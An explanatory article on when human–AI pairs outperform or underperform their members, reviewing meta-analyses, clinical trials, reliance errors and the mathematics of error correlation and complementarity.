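# When humans and AI working together do worse than either alone

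## What does it mean for a human and an AI to do worse together than alone?

In human–AI collaboration, a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) program share a task as a combined system, both contributing to one decision or product. For example, a radiologist reads a scan next to a program's diagnosis, or a lawyer corrects a contract that a language model has drafted. Organisations usually expect the person to catch the AI's mistakes and the AI to catch the person's, but in experiments the benefit is often smaller than they expect. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with an AI did better than people without one, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better at the task.

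### Three measurements

To tell whether a human and an AI do worse together than alone, we need three numbers: how well the human does the task alone, how well the AI does it alone, and how well they do it together. Vaccaro and colleagues call these H, AI and HAI, and use them to define two kinds of success. Augmentation means that the combined system does better than the human alone (HAI > H). Synergy, which some researchers call complementarity, means that it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone (HAI > max(H, AI)). Synergy always includes augmentation, but augmentation can easily occur without synergy, as some invented accuracies show.

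| Case | Human alone | AI alone | Combined system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 86% | Synergy, and so also augmentation |
| B | 70% | 80% | 76% | Augmentation without synergy |
| C | 80% | 70% | 76% | Neither: the human did better alone |
| D | 70% | 80% | 65% | Neither: worse than both |

Without the column for the AI alone, A and B both look like improvements. An employer in case B who compared staff with and without the tool would see a gain of six points, but wouldn't learn that the AI by itself would have added another four. Most experiments don't measure the AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 comparisons between people working with generative AI and people working without it. Only 171 of them included that measurement.

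Experiments have produced several of the outcomes in the table. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* gives two examples, both with AI systems from 2023 or earlier. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%, which is case B. In classifying images of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%, which is synergy.

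The baseline needs care because "the AI alone" can mean several things. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran a trivia tournament in which each team of experienced players agreed on an answer unaided, saw the answers of two AI teammates, and then settled on a final answer. The unaided answers were right 42.8% of the time and the final ones 81.7%. A randomly picked AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time, so the teams easily beat that baseline. Someone who chose the better AI for every question with perfect hindsight would have been right 77.6% of the time, and the teams beat that harder baseline by only 4.1 percentage points. This is synergy by either standard, but the conditions favored it, since the question writers had aimed for questions on which people and AI systems have different weaknesses.

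### Worse than the better one, or worse than both

"Worse than either alone" can mean that the combined system does worse than its better member, as in cases B and C, or worse than both members, as in case D. Researchers usually mean the first. In *AutoAnalysis*, for instance, Vaccaro and colleagues write that combinations "underperformed either humans or AI working alone", but the figure they base this on compares the combinations with whichever did better. The technical terms are ambiguous too. "Negative synergy" in the 2024 meta-analysis means worse than both, while *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) uses nearly the same words to mean worse than the better one.

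Human-AI teams commonly do worse than their better member, but they more rarely do worse than both. In the 2024 meta-analysis, the average combined system scored more than one standard deviation above its worse member. An example helps explain why. A human and an AI judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases. Both are right on 60 and both wrong on 10, while only the AI is right on 20 and only the human on the other 10. Alone, the human scores 70% and the AI 80%, as in case B. The human then sees the AI's answers, keeps every answer they agree on, and follows the AI on 60% of the disagreements, with no ability to tell its good advice from its bad. Together they get 76 right, made up of the 60 they agreed on, 12 of the 20 only the AI had right, and 4 of the 10 only the human had right. That is better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone.

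So a person can gain the six points of augmentation in case B without exercising any judgment. Anyone who follows the AI indiscriminately, however often, scores between 70 and 80. To score below 70, they would have to be more than twice as likely to follow the AI when it is wrong as when it is right. Ordinary carelessness would not cause that, but unusually persuasive AI errors might.

A pair can also do worse than either member alone by losing information that one of them had. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to assess as if they were at home. Some worked with one of three large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The models alone, given the full scenario,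 named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs. When choosing what to do next, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, the models alone were right 56.3% of the time, while people with and without them were right about equally often, at roughly 43%. People using the models therefore did worse than both the models alone and the control group at naming conditions, but worse than only the models at choosing what to do next.

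In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. The 94.9% baseline is generous, since patients at home do not type in a complete case description written by doctors. The models also date from 2024, but people can still work well with a model that old. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, one of the three models in the medical experiment, beat GPT-4o alone on a set of questions where people alone got 55.5% right.

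### Less accurate, slower or costlier

The figures so far measure accuracy, but a combined system can also be worse because it takes longer or costs more, and it can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another. Suppose an insurance assessor working alone decides 100 claims in ten hours and gets 90 right, but with an AI takes six hours and gets 87 right. The combination is worse if the three extra wrong decisions cost more than the four hours of work saved. A pooled average can't settle this because, as Vaccaro and colleagues warn in *AutoAnalysis*, putting speed, accuracy and creative quality on one statistical scale does not make them worth the same in practice.

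People may also misjudge whether their performance has improved or worsened. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which software developers took 19% longer on their tasks with early-2025 AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

An average can hide a loss even on a single measure. The same article describes a test in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated their concern about ten past intensive-care patients, with and without an AI early-warning tool. When the tool's predictions were most accurate, participants told emergencies from non-emergencies 53% to 67% better than they did unaided. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. A ward where the tool is usually right could therefore report a good average even if its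 nurses judged the remaining patients much worse than they would have alone. For such settings, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring a combined system by how often it makes each kind of error and how serious that error is, since a rare mistake can outweigh many small gains.

### Names for the errors

Much of the vocabulary is older than today's AI. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting or underusing it). They argued that misuse leads people to monitor badly and make biased decisions. They traced disuse largely to false alarms, and the false alarms to designers who ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose that a fault occurs in one case in 1,000, and that a detector catches every fault but also goes off in 5% of the cases without one. Operators then get about 50 false alarms for every real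 one, and may well start ignoring them all. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, abuse, for designers and managers automating whatever they can and leaving the rest to people, without regard for how well people can do what is left.

Current research mostly calls the two human errors over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting the AI when it is right). In the 100 invented cases, the indiscriminate follower makes 6 over-reliance errors and 8 under-reliance errors. The other 10 wrong answers are in cases where neither the human nor the AI was right.

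Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence. It is one cause of over-reliance, but a person may also weigh the evidence carefully and still be persuaded by a bad recommendation. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) sort decisions into eight patterns, according to whether the person's own judgment, the AI's output and the final decision were each right or wrong. They link automation bias to the pattern in which the person was right but the AI and the final decision were wrong. To observe that pattern, an experimenter has to record the person's judgment before showing the AI's, as in the trivia tournament, because otherwise nobody knows what the person would have answered without the advice.

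### Four ways of working together

Which of these errors a combined system is prone to depends on who does what, and in which order.

In the arrangement researchers have studied most, the AI advises and the human decides. More than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis work this way. The person sees both the case and the AI's recommendation, and must judge each time whether to follow it. They may rely on the AI too much or too little, and a person who is worse at the task than the AI may also be a poor judge of when the AI is wrong.

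The AI may instead draft while the human reviews, as with reports, contracts and computer code. A reviewer can easily correct the wording of a finished draft but miss a false claim or an omission. Reading closely enough to find such faults may take as long as writing the text would have. Starting from an AI draft does not always improve quality either. In a 2022 experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, summaries of online posts that people wrote from scratch scored 5.8 out of 7, the AI's summaries scored 4.7, and AI summaries that people then edited scored 5.5.

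AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, commonly ask a human for permission before actions such as deleting a file or sending a payment. Nearly all of these requests may be harmless, and approving them can become a habit. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" had already described how hard it is to monitor a machine that seldom fails. The problem gets worse as the number of requests grows, and an agent can produce them faster than anyone can examine them. Once requests exceed review capacity, meaning the amount of AI output that people can check properly in a given time, people approve some of them without a proper check.

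Finally, human and AI can each take different cases. A rule fixed in advance may assign the cases, or the AI may pass individual cases to a human, which researchers call deferral. In a 2023 image-classification experiment, also described by Vaccaro and colleagues, a model kept the images on which it predicted it would be more confident than a person and passed the rest to people. The combined system reached 84% accuracy, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. The danger is that a case may go to the wrong party, because the other party doesn't review it.

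One phase of the trivia tournament worked similarly. AI players could answer on their own, and their human teammates could only decide beforehand whether to mute them. One question began with a description of a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An AI player immediately interrupted with "Willy Wonka", at 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team asked to have that player muted. Muting helped eight of the nine teams. The ninth, a strong one, muted its AI teammates too readily and lost points they would have won.

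## How often does it happen, and in which tasks?

The trivia teams finished ahead of both their AI teammates, which is unusual. The broadest evidence on this comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They kept the 74 papers, out of 5,126, that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two combined. These papers described 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons.

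Some experiments measured accuracy, others errors or the quality of a product. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues calculated Hedges' g for each comparison:

g = J × (average of the combined system − average of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread, and J is a correction factor slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. If people alone average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, and people with an AI average 76.4, then g is about 0.64. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. These values don't translate directly into percentage points, because g also depends on the standard deviation. A loss of three points gives a g of −0.3 if the standard deviation is 10, and −0.6 if it is 5.

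The combined systems did better than people alone, with a medium-sized effect of +0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, with a small effect of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The combined system beat both the human and the AI in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy in decision tasks. Some of those leads are probably too small to distinguish from chance.

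### Where pairs gained and where they lost

Vaccaro and colleagues then split the comparisons by the kind of task, by whether the human or the AI was better at it alone, and by what the AI showed its user.

| Comparisons | Number | Synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Human better alone | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
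| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| AI explained its output | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| AI gave no explanation | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
| AI's confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
| AI's confidence not shown | 269 | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |

In a decision task, people choose from a set of options or give a number. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference in results between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks is not, and it comes from only 34 comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work suits a human-AI pair because some parts need a person's ideas or knowledge, while others are routine and can be left to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the human and the AI each made the whole decision, so one of them was redundant whenever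 they agreed.

Whether the person or the AI was better alone made a larger difference. The fake hotel reviews and the bird images come from the same set of experiments, with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was equally accurate on both tasks. The AI was better than people at judging the reviews, and the pair scored four points below the AI alone. For the birds, where people were better than the AI, the pair scored nine points above people alone. Thomas Malone, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, told MIT Sloan that a person who is better at a task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That is a plausible guess, but the meta-analysis didn't test it.

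The average of −0.23 therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose. The AI outperformed the human in 249 of the 370 comparisons, about two thirds. Weighting the table's two results by the number of comparisons behind each gives −0.21, close to the overall figure, whereas an even split would have given about −0.04. The AI improved people's performance by 0.74 when it was better than the human, and by 0.40 when the human was better. AI systems now outperform people at many more tasks than in 2023, so if the pattern holds, synergy should have become rarer and augmentation larger.

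Showing participants the AI's explanations or confidence made no significant difference, although researchers had studied both extensively. Whether the participants were experts also made no significant difference.

### How far the average can be trusted

The average stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out one experiment, paper or comparison at a time. But an organisation that knows only that it is pairing staff with an AI can predict very little from the average, because results vary so much between comparisons. The researchers estimated that 97.7% of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance in who took part. They put the standard deviation of the true effects at about 1.1. If those effects follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie between roughly −2.4 and +1.9, and about 42% are above zero.

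Journals might prefer studies in which the combination succeeds, and this publication bias would inflate the figures for both synergy and augmentation. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of it for augmentation but not for synergy, so the true augmentation figure may be below 0.64.

The experiments also tested a limited range of ways to divide the work. In almost all of them, a person made the final decision. Only three assigned sub-tasks to the human and the AI in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain.

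A reviewer of an earlier, much smaller version of the analysis objected to its measure, in comments published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The reviewer argued that if either the human or the AI is clearly better on average, combining them is unlikely to raise the average. Organisations keep people involved to prevent rare failures, and in software even a 0.1% error rate can be crippling. Enlarging the analysis from 25 papers to 74 did not settle the objection, since many of the added experiments also report only overall accuracy.

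The age of the AI systems is another problem. Many were simple statistical models, and teams using them did badly (−0.59), while teams using deep-learning systems roughly matched their better member (−0.02). In 65 comparisons, the experimenters had made up the AI's output. Results also improved with the year of publication, from −0.56 in 2020 and −0.47 in 2021 to 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, caution that the effect sizes come from experiments with mostly older, classifier-style systems and may not apply to current ones.

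### The same question for generative AI

On average, pairs of a human and a language model do not outperform both members, as they should by now if the trend had continued. *AutoAnalysis*, by Vaccaro and colleagues, included only peer-reviewed experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers. Augmentation was +0.53, and synergy was −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. Without eight outlying experiments, synergy was −0.20. The intervals for the old and new synergy figures overlap, so there is no good evidence that pairs have become better or worse since 2023.

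The new synergy figure comes from 54 experiments, while the one for augmentation comes from 451. Researchers who measure the AI alone may choose different tasks from researchers who don't. The AI agents that collected the data could also have made errors, although a second agent built on another company's model checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no mistakes. A more serious limitation is that the analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so it probably contains few experiments with the models of 2026.

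As in the earlier findings, AI helped people more when it outperformed them, which it did mostly in decision tasks. People and AI performed more alike in creation tasks. Unlike in 2024, explanations were associated with larger augmentation, and dividing the work between human and AI was associated with both larger augmentation and better synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these two associations as hypotheses to test. They compared many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

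### Doctors with language models

Several medical trials include all three measurements. The best known is dated because it used GPT-4 in late 2023. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 25 of 50 American physicians, chosen at random, access to the model. The other 25 had only conventional resources such as medical reference sites. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, then gave a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders who did not know which group the physician was in scored all of these answers.

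Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had a median of 74%. The estimated difference of two percentage points has an interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit and a small loss are both possible. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the physicians. Goh and colleagues refined the instructions they gave the model, while many of the physicians had hardly used a chatbot before. Missing answers also earned no points, which may have favored a model that fills in every field over a doctor short of time. Clinicians had already examined the patients and written up the findings, so the model's 92% score doesn't show how well it would do in a consultation.

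Later trials found more benefit for doctors, but still no synergy. In a trial of treatment decisions, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer than those without it, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). They did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2026) tested having the AI give its opinion either before or after the clinician. Both groups did better than clinicians without AI but worse than the AI alone.

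The trial with the most recent model is *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, published in June 2026. Ninety-seven clinicians, three quarters of them kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult cases without multiple-choice answers. Clinicians working without AI were right 37.2% of the time, those working with it 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone 77.1%.

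The last column of the table below shows how much of the AI's lead over the clinicians disappeared when they used it. At 0% they would have done no better than without it, and at 100% they would have matched the AI.

| Trial | Clinicians alone | With AI | AI alone | Share of the lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 90% | 67% |
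| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 90% | 47% |
| Kidney disease, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

The trials used different cases and scoring, so small differences between the rows mean little. But clinicians in the later trials gained roughly half to two thirds of the available improvement, compared with about a tenth in the first. The kidney specialists improved by 20 points but were still 20 points behind the model.

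In a few comparisons, doctors with AI did about as well as the AI alone. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, report average scores of 28.97 for physicians alone, 33.62 for physicians with AI and 33.80 for the AI alone. In the 2026 meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, people reading CT scans found 83% of fractures unaided and 88% with AI, while AI alone found 89%, with nearly equal rates of false alarms. However, only three studies included aided readers, and the three percentages come from different sets of studies.

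Written cases leave out much of a doctor's work, such as deciding what to ask. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, from September 2026, used simulated consultations, which are closer to practice. The rate of correct diagnoses rose from 65% to 75% with AI assistance, which is augmentation.

Pooling the medical trials doesn't yet help much in estimating how often this happens. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. In the two that gave combined scores for diagnosis and treatment, doctors working with AI scored an average of 4.9 points higher than doctors alone, but the result of a further study might fall anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested the AI alone, doctors working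 with AI did not consistently beat it.

### People without medical training

Doctors can recognise a sensible diagnosis when they see one. Participants seem to have had trouble with this in the experiment by Bean and colleagues, where people using chatbots named relevant conditions less often than the control group. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The participants' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. If participants had been good at picking out the right suggestions, the percentage correct would have been much higher in their answers than in the chatbots' suggestions.

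The models' advice could also depend on small differences in wording. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. A chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Testing a model without people would not have shown how badly the pairs would do. Bean and colleagues gave the models medical exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where its users scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated users did better than the real users, and their results only weakly predicted how the real users did.

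### Language-model pairs that beat both members

Some experiments with language models find synergy, even with older models. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* uses data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a model. GPT-4o alone was right 71% of the time, well above the human average, and people working with it did better still. Under the 2024 pattern, they should have done worse than GPT-4o alone, because it was the better of the two.

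The other model, Llama-3.1-8B, got only 39% right alone, yet it raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage points. People can't have gained this much just by copying a model that is usually wrong. They also improved on questions that the model could not solve alone. Working with Llama turned a wrong answer into a right one on an estimated 25% of questions and did the reverse on 12%. Everyone worked alone first, so practice might explain part of the gain, but a check that allowed for learning and fatigue gave the same main results.

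The same paper reanalyses an older dataset in which 1,621 people judged the sentiment of texts or solved logic problems. Those with AI help saw a fixed recommendation and an explanation, and couldn't ask the AI questions. On average, the pairs again did better than either people or the AI alone, but this time almost entirely because they followed the AI when it was right. They did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong, so their advantage depended on how often the AI was right. In the logic task, the advantage also disappeared when the analysis treated the questions as a sample from a larger set.

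Being able to question the AI may help people benefit from it, but conversation alone is not enough, since Bean and colleagues' participants also talked with GPT-4o. The tasks differed in what the user had to contribute. A multiple-choice question contains all the information needed to answer it, so the user can copy it into the chat, while someone describing an illness has to decide which symptoms to mention.

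## Under what conditions can a pair beat its better member?

When a person and an AI agree, the person has little reason to change the answer, so a pair's advantage has to come mostly from cases where they disagree. Campagner and colleagues worked out exactly how those disagreements must be resolved for the pair to beat its better member.

In these studies, a person first answers alone, then sees the AI's answer, then makes a final decision. Each of the eight possible patterns has a three-digit code for these steps, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In pattern 101, for example, the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the right answer. The counts below come from two studies, in which doctors read knee MRI scans and videos of growths in the bowel.

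| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Bowel endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both wrong, final decision wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Both wrong, final decision right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | Person rejected right advice | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | Person accepted right advice | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | Person accepted wrong advice | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | Person rejected wrong advice | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | Both right, final decision wrong | 11 | 173 |
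| 111 | Both right, final decision right | 947 | 6,464 |

### Rescued answers must outnumber spoiled ones

The AI is right in patterns 010, 011, 110 and 111. The final decision is right in 001, 011, 101 and 111. Subtracting the first total from the second cancels 011 and 111, which leaves:

final − AI = (101 + 001) − (010 + 110)

The person's first answer is right in 100, 101, 110 and 111, so in the same way:

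final − person = (011 + 001) − (100 + 110)

If the final decision always keeps an answer that the person and the AI share, patterns 001 and 110 never occur. The pair then beats the AI only if 101 is more common than 010, meaning that the person corrects the AI's wrong answers more often than he or she rejects its right ones. It beats the person only if 011 is more common than 100, meaning that the AI's advice changes more of the person's first answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Synergy requires both conditions. If the AI is the better member, the first condition is enough, because a pair that beats the AI then also beats the person.

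In the knee study, twelve radiologists were right 76% of the time alone, the AI was right 80% of the time, and together they were right 77% of the time. The radiologists corrected 202 AI errors but rejected 238 right AI answers, which left them with 36 fewer right answers than the AI. They lost another 10 by changing answers on which they and the AI had agreed.

The radiologists kept their first answer in 91% of the cases where only they were right, and in 84% of the cases where only the AI was right. They were therefore barely more likely to stand firm when they should have. How much more likely a person needs to be depends on the two kinds of disagreement. If only the AI is right in m cases and only the person in n, the person beats the AI when

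(share of right answers kept) ÷ (share of wrong answers kept) > m ÷ n

The radiologists reading knee scans were 1.08 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one. To beat the AI, they needed a ratio above m ÷ n, which was 284 ÷ 223, or 1.27. They would have beaten it if they had accepted 93 of its 284 useful corrections instead of 46. In the earlier example of 100 invented cases, only the AI is right in 20 and only the human is right in 10, so the human would have to be more than twice as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one.

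By contrast, the endoscopists were more accurate than the AI to begin with (77% against 73%), so to achieve synergy they had to beat their own accuracy. They accepted 827 useful corrections and 540 harmful ones, which raised their accuracy to 80%. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 36% of the time, compared with 9% for the radiologists. So when the human is the better member, a pair can make many over-reliance errors and still beat both members, as long as useful corrections outnumber harmful ones.

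### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues counted the patterns in seven studies and found synergy in three. In the last two columns below, the second number is how often the error was possible because only the AI or only the person was right.

| Study | Person | AI | Together | Right advice rejected (010) | Wrong advice accepted (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 238 of 284 | 21 of 223 |
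| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 102 of 173 | 12 of 83 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 649 of 1,025 | 75 of 485 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 350 of 534 | 61 of 397 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 9 of 47 | 5 of 50 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 345 of 519 | 141 of 635 |
| Bowel endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 251 of 1,078 | 540 of 1,494 |

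In the first four studies, the pair failed to beat its better member, which was the AI each time. Doctors in these studies rejected right advice about 6 to 11 times as often as they accepted wrong advice. When only the doctor was right, the doctor kept their answer at least 84% of the time. In three of the four studies, the pair would still have done worse than the AI if the doctors had never accepted a wrong answer. Campagner and colleagues' own counts therefore fit poorly with their explanation, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI leads people to stop correcting it.

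A simpler explanation is that these doctors usually kept their first answers. If the doctor is better than the AI, this habit does little harm, and even a slight tendency to switch in the right cases lets the pair beat the doctor alone. If the AI is better, the habit keeps the pair close to the doctor's level and below the AI's. This would also explain why, in the 2024 meta-analysis, pairs gained where people were better and lost where the AI was. Doctors who must give an answer before seeing the AI's may be especially reluctant to switch, so the pattern could differ where the AI answers first.

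The colitis study shows that a pair can achieve synergy while rejecting most of the right advice it gets. The doctors accepted only 174 of 519 useful corrections, but they accepted fewer harmful ones (141). They also corrected 52 answers that both they and the AI had got wrong, and spoiled only 15 that both had got right. That net gain of 37 correct answers made up more than half of their small overall gain.

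Seven studies is a small sample, and two of the three successes are modest. The nine-point gain on spinal X-rays comes from seven orthopaedists and twelve images. Synergy appeared in both studies that used a real AI system and in one of the five where researchers simulated the AI's output. But the doctors were also better than the AI in all three successes, so these counts can't show whether the synergy came from using a real AI or from the doctors being better than it.

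### Shared errors set a ceiling

Choosing between two members' answers can give a right answer only when at least one member is right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the highest accuracy that choosing could achieve on 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. The most common answer from panels of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and a Claude Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. Only the panel was right on 12.7% of the questions, and only the model on 15.5%. The largest possible gain over the better member is always the share of questions that only the weaker member gets right, here 12.7 points, so a perfect chooser would score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

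Error correlation determines how large those shares are. The usual measure, φ, is 0 if the two members' errors coincide only as often as chance would produce, and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. If e is the person's error rate and f the AI's, then

share both wrong = ef + φ √(e(1 − e) f(1 − f))

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and an AI is right 80% of the time. If their errors are uncorrelated (φ = 0), both are wrong on 6% of cases, so a pair that always chose the right answer when either member had it would score 94%. At φ = 0.5, the highest possible score falls to about 85%. At φ = 0.76, the person is also wrong whenever the AI is, so the pair can score at most 80%, the same as the AI alone.

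A pair can fall far short of a high ceiling. The counts for the knee scans give an error correlation of about 0.04, so a perfect chooser would have been right 95% of the time, but the radiologists reached only 77%. In the bowel endoscopy study, the correlation was about 0.36 and the ceiling was lower, at 87%, but the pair beat both its members.

The ceiling applies when the final answer has to be one of the two that the members gave. With numerical estimates, a pair can exceed it by averaging. If a person estimates 8, the AI estimates 12 and the truth is 10, the average is exactly right although neither member was. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proposes comparing every pair with the perfect chooser instead of the better member. A person who only picks one of the two answers can at best match that stricter standard.

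### How similar are human and AI errors?

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs, all now old, sorted the same 4,800 images. A statistical model then combined the human and program answers, weighing each side's confidence. The people never saw the programs' answers.

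The model's estimated correlation between the two sides' underlying confidence was about 0.4 for a person and a program, about 0.7 for two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two programs. Shi and colleagues found the same ordering with recent language models, with a φ of 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between the Sonnet model and Google's Gemini. A person can therefore add something to an AI that a second, equally good AI would not.

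Steyvers and colleagues derived a formula for how much a partner adds. In their model, each member receives a noisy signal about the right answer. If two members are equally able and their noise has correlation ρ, the best possible combination has a signal √(2 ÷ (1 + ρ)) times as strong as either member's. If each member is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the best combination is right 88% of the time at ρ = 0, 84% at ρ = 0.4 and 82% at ρ = 0.7. The gain disappears only at ρ = 1. With unequal members, the gain also depends on the gap between them, and it disappears if the weaker signal is ρ times as strong as the stronger one.

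Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" in an unusual sense, comparing a human–machine pair with a pair of humans and a pair of machines rather than with its own two members. By that test, the mixed pair won only when the difference in accuracy between the human and the machine fell within a fairly narrow range.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim that no pair can gain by weighing confidence if the correlation between its members' errors is above a sharp threshold. This threshold is not a safe guide for deciding whether to form a pair. For two members with 80% accuracy they put it at 0.8, but their formula gives 3.2, and a correlation can't exceed 1. They also state the threshold at the decisive step of their proof without deriving it, and it contradicts the formula from Steyvers and colleagues, by which equally able members gain at any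 correlation below 1.

These correlations describe people who have not seen the AI's answer, and seeing it can make their errors more like the AI's. Shi and colleagues gave some panels three candidate answers from the Sonnet model, each with a short rationale. On questions the model got wrong when tested alone, these panels' accuracy was 20.6%, against 36.7% for unassisted panels. On questions it got right, their accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher than that of unassisted panels. Overall accuracy hardly differed (61.7% against 62.5%). The comparison was not a randomised experiment, so other differences between the panels may have contributed.

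### Knowing whom to trust in which cases

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) analyse what a pair needs, besides different errors, to beat its better member. They divide cases into kinds and assume that the pair's average error on each kind lies between the person's and the AI's, depending on how much weight the person's judgment gets.

In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. Alone, the doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average, and an algorithm is off by 0.5. Patient records come in two equally common kinds. The algorithm is better on the first kind, and the doctors are better on the second. In both versions below, the doctors give their own judgment a weight of 25% on the first kind and 75% on the second.

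| | Doctor's error (first kind, second kind) | Algorithm's error (first kind, second kind) | Pair's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar strengths | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Distinct strengths | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.45 |

The doctors' average error, the algorithm's average error and the weights are the same in both versions. Only the pair in the second version beats the algorithm's average error of 0.5, because its members' strengths differ enough.

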